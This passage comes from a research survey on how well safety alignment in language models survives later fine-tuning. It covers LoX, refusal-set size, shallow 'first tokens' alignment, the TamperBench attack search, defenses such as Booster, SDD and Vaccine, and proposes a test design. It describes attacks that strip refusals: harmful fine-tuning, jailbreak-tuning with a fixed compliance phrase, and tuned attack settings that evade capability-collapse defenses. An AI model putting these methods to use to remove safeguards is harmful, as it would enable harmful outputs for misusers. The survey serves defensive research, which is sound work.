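To explain the GSM8K result, Perin and colleagues compared weights. Let $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$ be the change that alignment made to a weight matrix and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ the change from later fine-tuning. A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$ into directions, ordered by how much of the change each one accounts for. The first $k$ directions, the columns of $U_k$, form the "safety subspace". Then

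$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\|U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|}, \qquad R_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\|U_kU_k^{\top}(\Delta W_{\text{align}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}})\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}}\|}.$$

$R_{\text{align}}$ is the size of the alignment change inside the subspace divided by its total size. $R_{\text{ft}}$ is the same measure for the total change after fine-tuning. If $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ is below 1, the subspace holds a smaller share of the total change after fine-tuning than it did of the alignment change.

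Suppose alignment moves the weights 4 units inside the subspace and 3 units outside it. The two parts are at right angles, so the total change is 5 units and $R_{\text{align}} = 4/5 = 0.8$. Fine-tuning then increases the outside part to 7.5 units and leaves the inside part unchanged. The total is now 8.5 units, so $R_{\text{ft}} = 4/8.5 = 0.47$. The ratio $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ is 0.59, about two-fifths below 1, although fine-tuning removed none of the original safety change. Perin and colleagues interpret a low ratio as diminished safety knowledge, but unrelated changes can also lower it by increasing the total.

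With $k = 10$, the measured ratio was 0.39 for the model aligned on 22,500 examples and 0.56 for the one aligned on 65,600. With $k = 2{,}000$, the ratios were 0.72 and 0.79, so most of the difference between the models is in the largest directions. The longer alignment run probably moved the weights further, so the same GSM8K training would dilute the change less.

Their defense, LoX, gives better evidence that these directions matter. It adds no data and no training, and only enlarges the part of the alignment change inside the subspace:

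$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\, U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W_{\text{align}}.$$

With six directions and $\alpha = 1.25$, LoX reduced attack success after fine-tuning on Pure Bad from 63% to 9%. The modified model was less helpful before fine-tuning (1.79 on a five-point scale, down from 2.08) and answered some harmful requests with just "No". On the model with 22,500 alignment examples, LoX raised the success rate of identity shifting from 69.3% to 81.3%.

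### More refusals, with harmful data afterward

When Hsiung and colleagues imitated Llama-2-7B-chat, they varied the number of refusals copied from the chat model, from none to all 7,774, and kept the UltraChat conversations the same. They took the test prompts from HEx-PHI, a separate benchmark of harmful instructions.

One later task was Pure Bad. The other three, which contain no deliberately harmful data, were 100 Alpaca examples with answers in list form, 52,000 general Alpaca examples, and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations to summarize. The table gives harmful scores in percent. The sets of 1,000 and 5,000 were chosen at random.

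| Safety examples | Before | After Pure Bad | After lists | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 7,774 | 3.3 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

Training on a thousand refusals lowered the starting harmful score by almost 42 points, but after fine-tuning on Pure Bad, the model was as harmful as one trained on no refusals. Training on the full set lowered the final score by about 11 points. Fine-tuning on the lists, which include tips for staying healthy, did at least as much damage as fine-tuning on the harmful examples.

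Training on more refusals mostly lowered the starting harmful score and did little to slow the damage. Fine-tuning on Pure Bad raised the score by 54.7 points with 1,000 refusals, 60.0 with 5,000 and 60.7 with 7,774. The safer models' scores could rise further because they started lower, but the increases were also similar as a share of the possible increase, at 70%, 64% and 63%.

The timing of the safety data had a larger effect than its amount. SafeInstr, an existing defense, mixes safe examples into the user's data. Adding about ten such examples to the 100 harmful pairs cut the final score of the model without safety alignment from 75.3% to 49.0%, a bigger improvement than training on 7,774 refusals beforehand.

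The benefit of a larger set is also less clear on other models. These are the harmful scores after Pure Bad.

| Model | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75.3 | 76.3 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 82.3 | 84.0 | 78.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.0 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 86.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.3 | 52.7 | 86.3 | 89.7 |

The two Llama models improved with more refusals, and Gemma-2-2B hardly changed. Gemma-2-9B was far safer with 1,000 refusals than with more. Two other sets of 1,000 refusals gave similar results (48.7% and 54.0%), so the result can't be due to one lucky run. Hsiung and colleagues don't offer a reason for it.

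### Refusals that resemble the later task

Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied whether it matters which refusals the model learns. They suspected that safety training on a narrow range of examples would fail when the later data resembled those examples. For each refusal, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the hidden state at its last token and the examples in the later task. They built safety sets from the most and least similar refusals.

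Without an added defense, the similar set left the model more harmful in 31 of 32 comparisons across four models, four tasks and two set sizes. Many of the individual gaps are small enough to be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to produce gaps in the same direction 31 times out of 32.

But part of the difference existed before the later fine-tuning. On Gemma-2-2B with 5,000 refusals, the starting harmful score averaged 32.3% for the similar sets and 23.3% for the dissimilar ones, and the final gaps were only 5 to 8 points. The similar refusals may have been worse safety data. On Llama-2-7B, the starting scores were nearly equal, so the final gaps are better evidence, but they averaged only 2 to 3 points.

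The standard BeaverTails recipe takes its alignment and attack questions from the same dataset, so if similarity between the two weakens safety training, the recipe tests an unfavorable case.

### When more safe data ended worse

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found the opposite effect of set size. The group, which overlaps with the BeaverTails team, used SFT to train Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe BeaverTails answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were. Models trained on more safe data started out safer, but became harmful faster and ended up more harmful. The faster decline is unsurprising because a safer model has further to fall, but that doesn't explain the worse final score.

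Their explanation is that a fine-tuned model tends to revert to the behavior it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They treat training as data compression, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Under their assumptions, as $D_3$ grows, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens faster than its compression of the pretraining data by a factor proportional to

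$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. For Llama 2, which was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, 5,000 safe answers of 100 tokens each would make $k$ about 4 million.

The theory ignores the order of training, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, all of which affect how long an in-house alignment stage lasts. It also compares two datasets within one model. It doesn't predict that 10,000 safe answers would leave a model worse off than 1,000, so that claim depends on the experiment.

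Ji and colleagues also tested whether moving back toward the base model is easier than moving away from it. They saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training on earlier checkpoints' outputs gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gaps were often tiny, and the loss may have been lower only because earlier checkpoints write more predictable text. In further tests, larger models and models with more pretraining lost their alignment faster at first and more slowly later. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples, arguing that those with large gradients cause most of the reversion.

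Hsiung and colleagues' results partly fit this account, since the Llama-2-7B with 1,000 refusals returned to the level of the model trained without refusals. But more refusals left it safer rather than less safe. The results may differ because Ji and colleagues used no general instruction data, so extra safe answers may also have taught the base model to write fuller harmful ones, as in *Vaccine*. Hsiung and colleagues' models had all learned to answer by training on UltraChat, so extra refusals would not have this side effect.

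### Safety in the first few tokens

Another explanation for fragile safety training is that it mostly affects how an answer begins. As Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out, the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product small by lowering only the first factor. The model will then refuse in normal use but may still complete a harmful answer that someone has started.

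Even a base model rarely answers harmfully if its answer begins with a refusal. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of HEx-PHI prompts, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also found that, on harmful answers, the base model's predictions differed most from Llama-2-7B-chat's at the first few tokens.

Harmful fine-tuning changes the same tokens. When they trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens had the largest losses and gradients, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. They then changed the training loss to

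$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where a large $\beta_t$ limits how far the model can move from the aligned model's prediction for token $t$. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on the harmful examples, attack success was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary SFT. This is stronger evidence than the token-by-token comparison because it changes the proposed cause and observes the effect.

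Safety training that reaches further into the answer doesn't necessarily survive harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on refusals that interrupt a harmful answer partway through. This cut attack success from 51.5% to 2.9% when the answer already began with ten harmful tokens. The model's safety also held up better under harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke it.

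### What survives inside the model

A model that has stopped refusing may still represent harmful text differently from harmless text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then training a linear classifier, or probe, on the hidden state at that marker to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

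They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful answers. In tests that began with a harmful partial answer, the probe still stopped about 90% of the answers on Gemma and nearly all of them on Llama. After 1,000 steps on harmless Alpaca data, it stopped more than 99% on Gemma when the answer already contained 100 harmful tokens. By contrast, a version of Gemma trained to refuse partway through an answer went from refusing 90% of the time in the same test to 10% after only 50 steps on Alpaca.

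These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly breaks the link between recognizing harm and refusing. That would fit the quick repairs in *SLDR*, which needed only 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. However, the signal may not come from safety training. Pretraining data includes plenty of text about crime and violence, so a base model might separate harmful from harmless text just as well. Running the same probe on the base versions would test this. The probe would also be worth trying on models aligned in-house, where a few thousand examples may have added little to what the models learned in pretraining.

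### SFT against preference training

Huang and colleagues recommend RLHF over SFT for alignment, but their recommendation is not a measurement of how long each lasts. A direct test would align two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with SFT and the other with DPO, match their starting harmful scores, and attack both in the same way. No such experiment seems to have been published.

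*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) comes fairly close to comparing how durable different alignment methods are. It tests SFT, DPO and ORPO, each with rank-16 LoRA. ORPO, which adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the SFT loss, was better at making models unsafe than even SFT of all the weights. But the paper uses these methods to remove safety training or restore it afterward, so the result doesn't show which one gives the most durable alignment.

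Theory gives some reason to expect similar weaknesses. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that both SFT and DPO concentrate on the start of an answer. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict the rest, so the later tokens have little left to teach it. If the model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at that point is less than

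$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is a constant. For a probability of 99%, this is $0.14\,C$. But the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were nearer 50%, which gives a limit of $C$ and so guarantees no reduction. Their measurements support the general idea, since probabilities did rise after the first few tokens, but not the strong form of the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends the argument to RLHF, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction.

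The details of preference training can matter as much as the choice of method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. It also resisted attacks that start the answer for the model, but this doesn't guarantee that it would resist fine-tuning.

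Results on Pure Bad can be roughly compared across two papers. After fine-tuning on it, Llama-2-7B ended at 63% when Perin and colleagues had trained it with DPO on 65,600 comparisons, and at 64.0% when Hsiung and colleagues had trained it with SFT on data that included 7,774 refusals. Perin and colleagues used a much stronger attack, with 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 against 25 steps at 0.00001, a 20-fold difference in steps multiplied by learning rate. The DPO model might therefore have been more durable, but it also had far more safety data, and the two groups used different test prompts and judges.

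### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence that more safety training helps against harmful fine-tuning comes mainly from the two Llama models of Hsiung and colleagues, where the full safety set lowered the final score by 9 to 11 points. Their Gemma results and the experiment by Ji and colleagues are evidence against this. The evidence is somewhat stronger for harmless fine-tuning, where Perin and colleagues and Hsiung and colleagues both found larger benefits on Llama-2-7B. A team that aligns its own model should therefore try at least two sizes of safety set before claiming that a defense works in general.

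None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a developer's post-training. Meta used about 2.9 million comparisons for Llama-2-chat, roughly 44 times the largest set in *LoX*, and NVIDIA's safety set for Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 17 times as many examples as the 7,774 refusals. The developers' data is also more varied, so extending the trend to their scale would be guesswork. Llama-2-7B-chat is one reason for caution, because in Qi and colleagues' tests its attack success rate was only 3.3% after fine-tuning on GSM8K but 88.9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Durability under harmless fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to durability under attack.

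## Repeating the test on released post-trained models

A defense that works on a base model with in-house alignment may work only because that alignment was brief. Repeating the test on released post-trained models would help check this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a shared set of attacks and tests, and ran it on 21 open-weight models.

### How TamperBench works

Sixteen of the models form eight pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. They come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened with a defense and released.

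Hossain and colleagues attacked each model in nine ways. Two attacks train on harmless text from books, changing either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. Another two do the same with harmful answers, and a fifth uses those answers in French. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed phrase to every harmful example so that the model learns to comply when the phrase appears. In the competing-objectives form, the phrase claims that the answer is for educational use. The ninth attack optimizes artificial input vectors to push the model toward a harmful answer, without changing the weights.

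Each fine-tuning attack on each model had 40 trials with different settings. Optuna, a search program, chose the learning rate, number of steps, prompt format and LoRA rank for each trial based on the results of earlier ones. Every attack had 1,350 training examples. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives about 1.02 for the most intense setting (1,024 steps at 0.001) and 0.02 for the standard attack in *Booster*, where only 10% of the data is harmful. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run a search like this, whereas *Booster* assumes an attacker who controls only the data.

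The measure of harm is StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. A judge model, GPT-4o mini in the main results, decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$). It also rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. A vague or garbled answer gets a low score even if the model complied. The harmful score counts the same answer as a complete failure if the classifier flags it.

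To choose among the 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues kept only those that satisfied

$$U_{\text{after}} \ge 0.9\,U_{\text{before}},$$

where $U$ is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. From these trials they reported the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

Without the limit, the search can select an attack that breaks the model. On Qwen3-8B, the full fine-tuning attack with the highest score cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complies with dangerous requests but may not help much in carrying them out. Defenses such as SDD are meant to ruin a model's general ability when someone attacks it. The limit also makes the test fair to these defenses, because an attack that triggers the collapse doesn't count as a success.

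MMLU-Pro seems to be a reasonable stand-in for tests of other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

### Base models against post-trained models

At least one attack raised the score above 0.74 within the limit on each of the 21 models. The competing-objectives attack produced the highest score on 14 of them. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks, whether or not they had been post-trained.

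Smaller models differed more. The table shows a second judge's average scores under malicious attacks. This judge is a small model that Hossain and colleagues ran locally. Its scores are lower than GPT-4o mini's, but the differences go in the same direction.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
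| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The post-trained models were less harmful than their base versions in all four Qwen3 pairs and more harmful in all three Llama pairs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version averaged 0.84. After the attacks, the post-trained model still refused 15% of the time, compared with 9% for the base model, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing. Based on these figures and the StrongREJECT formula, refusals account for roughly 60% of the gap and the quality of the answers accounts for the rest.

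For Llama, Hossain and colleagues think the instruct models scored higher because they wrote better harmful answers. This fits the 8B pair, where both versions refused 10% of the time and the instruct model's answers were a little more specific and convincing. It can't be the whole explanation at 1B, because the base model also refused more often than the instruct model (20% vs. 12%).

They also read ten answers from each of several models. Before the attack, the Llama-3-8B base model mostly continued the prompt instead of answering it, and it still did so in three cases after harmful fine-tuning. After the same attack, the instruct model answered directly all ten times. An attack on a base model therefore has to teach it to answer as well as to comply, as with the unaligned Llama-2-7B in *Vaccine*.

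A low score before the attack can be misleading for the same reason. The Mistral-7B base model started at 0.31 and its instruct version at 0.64, but four of the base model's ten answers were incoherent. A base model can also have some safety behavior. Qwen3-4B-Base refused four of the ten harmful prompts before the attack, perhaps because its pretraining data contained chatbot conversations.

None of these base models had an in-house alignment stage, so the comparison is between a developer's full post-training and none. It suggests that a strong enough attack removes most of the effect of either narrow or full safety training, though it doesn't directly compare the two. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, in-house alignment on Llama-2-7B likewise made almost no difference at a poison ratio of 0.4. To compare how durable two kinds of safety training are, a researcher needs an attack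 weak enough to leave some of their effect in place.

Larger models were no harder to attack. Using LoRA, 30 trials and only 64 harmful examples, Hossain and colleagues reached 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8B versions. The competing-objectives attack reached 0.88 on Qwen3-32B and 0.89 on Qwen3-8B. They didn't attack a base model at either larger size, so we can't tell whether the effect of post-training changes with scale.

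### Seven defenses on three starting models

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven alignment-stage defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the post-trained Qwen3-8B. The defenses were Booster, Targeted Vaccine, TAR, SDD, CRL, CTRL and RSN-Tune. CRL makes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts cluster together, CTRL rewrites the training data into text that is more predictable to the model, and RSN-Tune trains only neurons that respond to harmful prompts.

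Most defenses made little difference under the full search. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, the average score under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

CTRL and Targeted Vaccine harmed the Llama models more than they weakened the attack. The average harm score was still at least 0.70, while MMLU-Pro accuracy before the attack fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is below the score of about 10% expected from guessing. The 10% limit no longer serves its purpose here, because the models have almost no measured ability left to protect.

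Ordinary SFT seems to have caused the collapse in accuracy, at least for CTRL. Hossain and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same mixture of Alpaca, Dolly (another instruction dataset) and BeaverTails data without CTRL's rewriting, and the model's accuracy collapsed too. With Targeted Vaccine, the instruct model copied answers from the examples in the prompt, and it often refused harmless questions when the prompt had no examples. Liu and colleagues had measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on the user's task, which can hide this kind of failure. Both results give further reason to test a released model's general ability before and after any extra alignment stage.

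A null result for a rebuilt defense could also mean that the rebuild was faulty. Hossain and colleagues checked each one against a milder attack or a published result:

- Booster lowered the score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03.
- Targeted Vaccine gave 7% harmful answers on Llama-2-7B at a poison ratio of 0.1, compared with about 15% in the original paper.
- SDD did little until they raised its learning rate to 40 times the published value.
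- RSN-Tune showed no benefit, but neither did its original code.

Booster, SDD and Targeted Vaccine all worked in the mild setting, so they probably failed under the full search because the attack was strong.

Hossain and colleagues then weakened the attack, allowing at most 64 steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. With batches of 16, the model trains on about 20 harmful examples at most. They searched for the best attack within these limits on each undefended model, tuned the defense against it, and then repeated the search on the tuned model. The second search matters because a defense tuned against one fixed attack may fail if the attacker changes a setting.

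Tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 (88%) on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 (27%) on Llama-3-8B, even though Booster's settings were tuned separately for each model. The models differ in both family and post-training, so we can't tell from this result which difference mattered. A simplified TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the strong LoRA attack, the score ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of both defenses.

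Without a defense, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.39 under the weakened attack and its base version scored 0.56, although the two had scored almost the same under the full search. Meta's post-training seems to give some protection against a small attack, though this is based on one search per model.

In the Llama-3-8B result, unlike the other two, the "undefended" model is the raw base model, which has had no safety training. Booster includes safety training, so the drop from 0.56 to 0.41 combines the effect of that training with the effect of Booster's added term. Using a base model aligned with ordinary SFT as the undefended baseline, as *Booster* does, would separate the two effects.

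### How the ranking of defenses changes

Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing SDD on both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. The table gives the percentage of answers with the highest harm rating before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | Llama-2-7B-chat, before | Llama-2-7B-chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
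| SimPO | 40.0 | 63.3 | 0 | 34.2 |
| DeepAlign | 18.1 | 42.4 | 0 | 42.7 |
| SDD | 15.1 | 18.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted Vaccine | 16.6 | 26.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Booster | 0 | 53.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| TAR | Not tested | Not tested | 3.3 | 60.0 |

SDD performed best on both models. Preference training with SimPO was the worst method on the base model, where it did worse than no defense, but it was second best on the chat model. DeepAlign made no difference on the base model but nearly halved the rate on the chat model. Testing only the base model would have suggested that neither SimPO nor DeepAlign works.

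The evidence for this reversal is stronger on the chat model. The base model's test probably had about 30 prompts, so SimPO's 20-point disadvantage there is only about 1.6 standard errors. SimPO's 46-point advantage on the chat model is too large to be due to chance, even with a test that small.

One plausible explanation is that SimPO and DeepAlign strengthen refusals that a model already gives. Llama-2-7B-chat already refused far more often than the base model, which rarely refused. SimPO raised the base model's rate to 40.0% before any attack, possibly because it taught the model to give fuller answers. The results for the undefended models fit this account, since the chat model gave the worst kind of answer almost twice as often as the base model after the attack. This matches the better-written harmful answers from Llama 3 instruct models in TamperBench.

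Targeted Vaccine and Booster ran only on the base model and TAR only on the chat model, so their rankings can't be compared. On the base model, Booster looks worse at 53.3% than no defense at 43.3%, but the undefended model was a raw base model that didn't answer well.

SDD worked on both models but failed against a stronger attack. The rebuilt version still resisted fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, and its general ability fell after 50 or 100. But when Hossain and colleagues searched over attack settings on newer models, they found some that made the model harmful without the collapse in general ability that SDD relies on. Getting the same result on a base model and its chat version therefore doesn't replace testing against a stronger attack.

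In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how well defenses work as an attack continues. They applied six defenses, including Vaccine, Booster and SDD, to four released chat models. They then trained each model on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails pairs for three epochs at each of three learning rates, saving 21 checkpoints per run. In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start.

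Whether the defenses could be ranked often depended on the starting model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with StrongREJECT harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. Another result concerns VAA, a defense that trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights and concentrates on the safety examples the model currently handles worst. Its harm score never exceeded 0.069 on Zephyr-7B. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, its harm score rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its accuracy on general tests fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to guessing.

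VAA succeeded on Zephyr but also lowered the model's general capability. Before the attack, the defended model scored 42.5% on the general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run, so this single good result needs repeating. They advise attacking an undefended model with the same recipe and tracking capability throughout.

The tests in Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, gave a more stable order. The models listed in its results table as "Llama-3.1 8B", "Qwen 2.5 7B" and "Llama-2 7B" are all released chat or instruct models, and the rows labeled "Base" give their scores before fine-tuning. The tests used clean fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset with no deliberately harmful examples. The table below gives the percentage of harmful answers to 382 AdvBench prompts.

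| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 25.5 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Vaccine | 21.3 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Bach and colleagues' repair | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

SaLoRA keeps the user's adapter from disturbing the model's safety features. Bach and colleagues' method repairs the model after fine-tuning by making harmful text less likely while keeping its performance on the user's data nearly constant. Apart from ties at zero, the methods rank in the same order on all three models.

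Vaccine lowered the rate by only 4 to 5 points each time. With 382 prompts, a gap of that size on one model could be chance, but three gaps in the same direction are more convincing. Vaccine's side effect on GSM8K scores varied much more. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 72.4% to 39.5% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 60.2% to 74.3%. A test on Qwen alone would have missed the large drop on Llama.

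The run used no harmful data, so this ranking might change under an attack. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), an earlier version of TamperBench, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on seven tasks with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful data. It counted an answer to an AdvBench prompt as a successful attack if the answer contained no refusal keyword. With clean data, ordinary LoRA and Vaccine had attack success rates between 12% and 25%, while Lisa reached 39% on one task. With 30% harmful data, the order reversed. On Alpaca, for example, Lisa's rate was 18.6% and the other two had 38.5%. Lisa may do best under attack because it includes safety training during user fine-tuning.

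### A minimal design with two starting models

These experiments suggest a small test that most teams could run. It uses a base model and its chat version, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that both share the same pretraining. The team prepares five models.

| Starting model | Safety training before the attack |
|---|---|
| Base | In-house alignment with ordinary SFT |
| Base | In-house alignment with the defense |
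| Released chat | None added |
| Released chat | The same ordinary SFT stage |
| Released chat | The same stage with the defense |

The ordinary SFT stage on the chat model is a control, because in-house alignment can make an instruct model more harmful. A defense that acts during or after user fine-tuning doesn't need this control, so four combinations remain to be tested.

Each model then goes through user fine-tuning twice, once with clean data and once with poisoned data, using the same task, settings and number of examples. That makes ten runs per seed and 30 for three seeds. At the speeds reported in *Booster* for a 7B model, these runs and the ordinary SFT alignment would take a little over six hours of computing, and the defense's own alignment would take additional time.

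For each starting model, the defense's gain $G$ is the attack-caused harm (poisoned score minus clean score) of the model with ordinary SFT minus that of the defended model. The comparison between starting models is then

$$G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{chat}}.$$

This difference combines eight scores, so its error is large. With 700 test prompts and scores near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points if the scores are independent, before counting differences between training runs. A gap of less than about 10 points is weak evidence that the defense works better on one model. Akram and colleagues rightly declined to rank three defenses whose resilience scores spanned 12.5 points, because two runs of one configuration had differed by 9.

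The final harmful scores need reporting too. If the chat model as released ends up safer than the version with the defense, a provider has no reason to use the defense, however large $G$ is.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The defense helps on both models | The benefit doesn't depend on the brief in-house alignment, at least for this family and attack | Attack for longer, search over the settings and measure capability |
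| It helps only on the base model | It may compensate for weak in-house alignment, or the attack may have barely damaged the undefended chat model | Strengthen the attack until the undefended chat model clearly fails |
| It helps only on the chat model | It may rely on refusals or general ability that the base model lacks | Add refusals and ordinary instructions to the base model's alignment data |
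| It helps on neither model | The defense may not work, the rebuild may be faulty, or the attack may overwhelm everything | Reproduce a published result, then weaken the attack |

The same attack can be too weak for one starting model, as *SLDR*'s was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and too strong for the other. Saving checkpoints during the poisoned run, as Zloczower and colleagues did, helps with both problems and takes almost no extra effort. The team can compare the defenses after the same number of steps, and again at the points where the two undefended models have lost a similar amount of safety.

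## Judging whether a result holds for frontier models

A defense that helps on both Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version may still fail on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Whether a small-model result carries over depends on the claim. Evidence from large models is strong for the claim that fine-tuning can remove safety behavior, but not for claims about how much damage a given attack does or whether one defense is better than another.

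### Fine-tuning can remove safety behavior

Researchers have tested this directly on commercial and large open-weight models, so nobody has to infer it from small ones.

In the best-known early test, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked Llama-2-7B-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They trained each model for five epochs on 10 to 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) for 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. Training on ten examples raised Llama's average from 1.06 to 3.58 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 1.13 to 4.75. This took five weight updates for Llama and cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

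Newer commercial models were also vulnerable. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) attacked the most powerful models that large providers then offered for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and concluded that models efficiently learn to comply with jailbreaks. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that preference fine-tuning, which some commercial services support, can weaken refusals even when the data looks harmless. It cautions that a deployed service may have further safeguards, such as human review.

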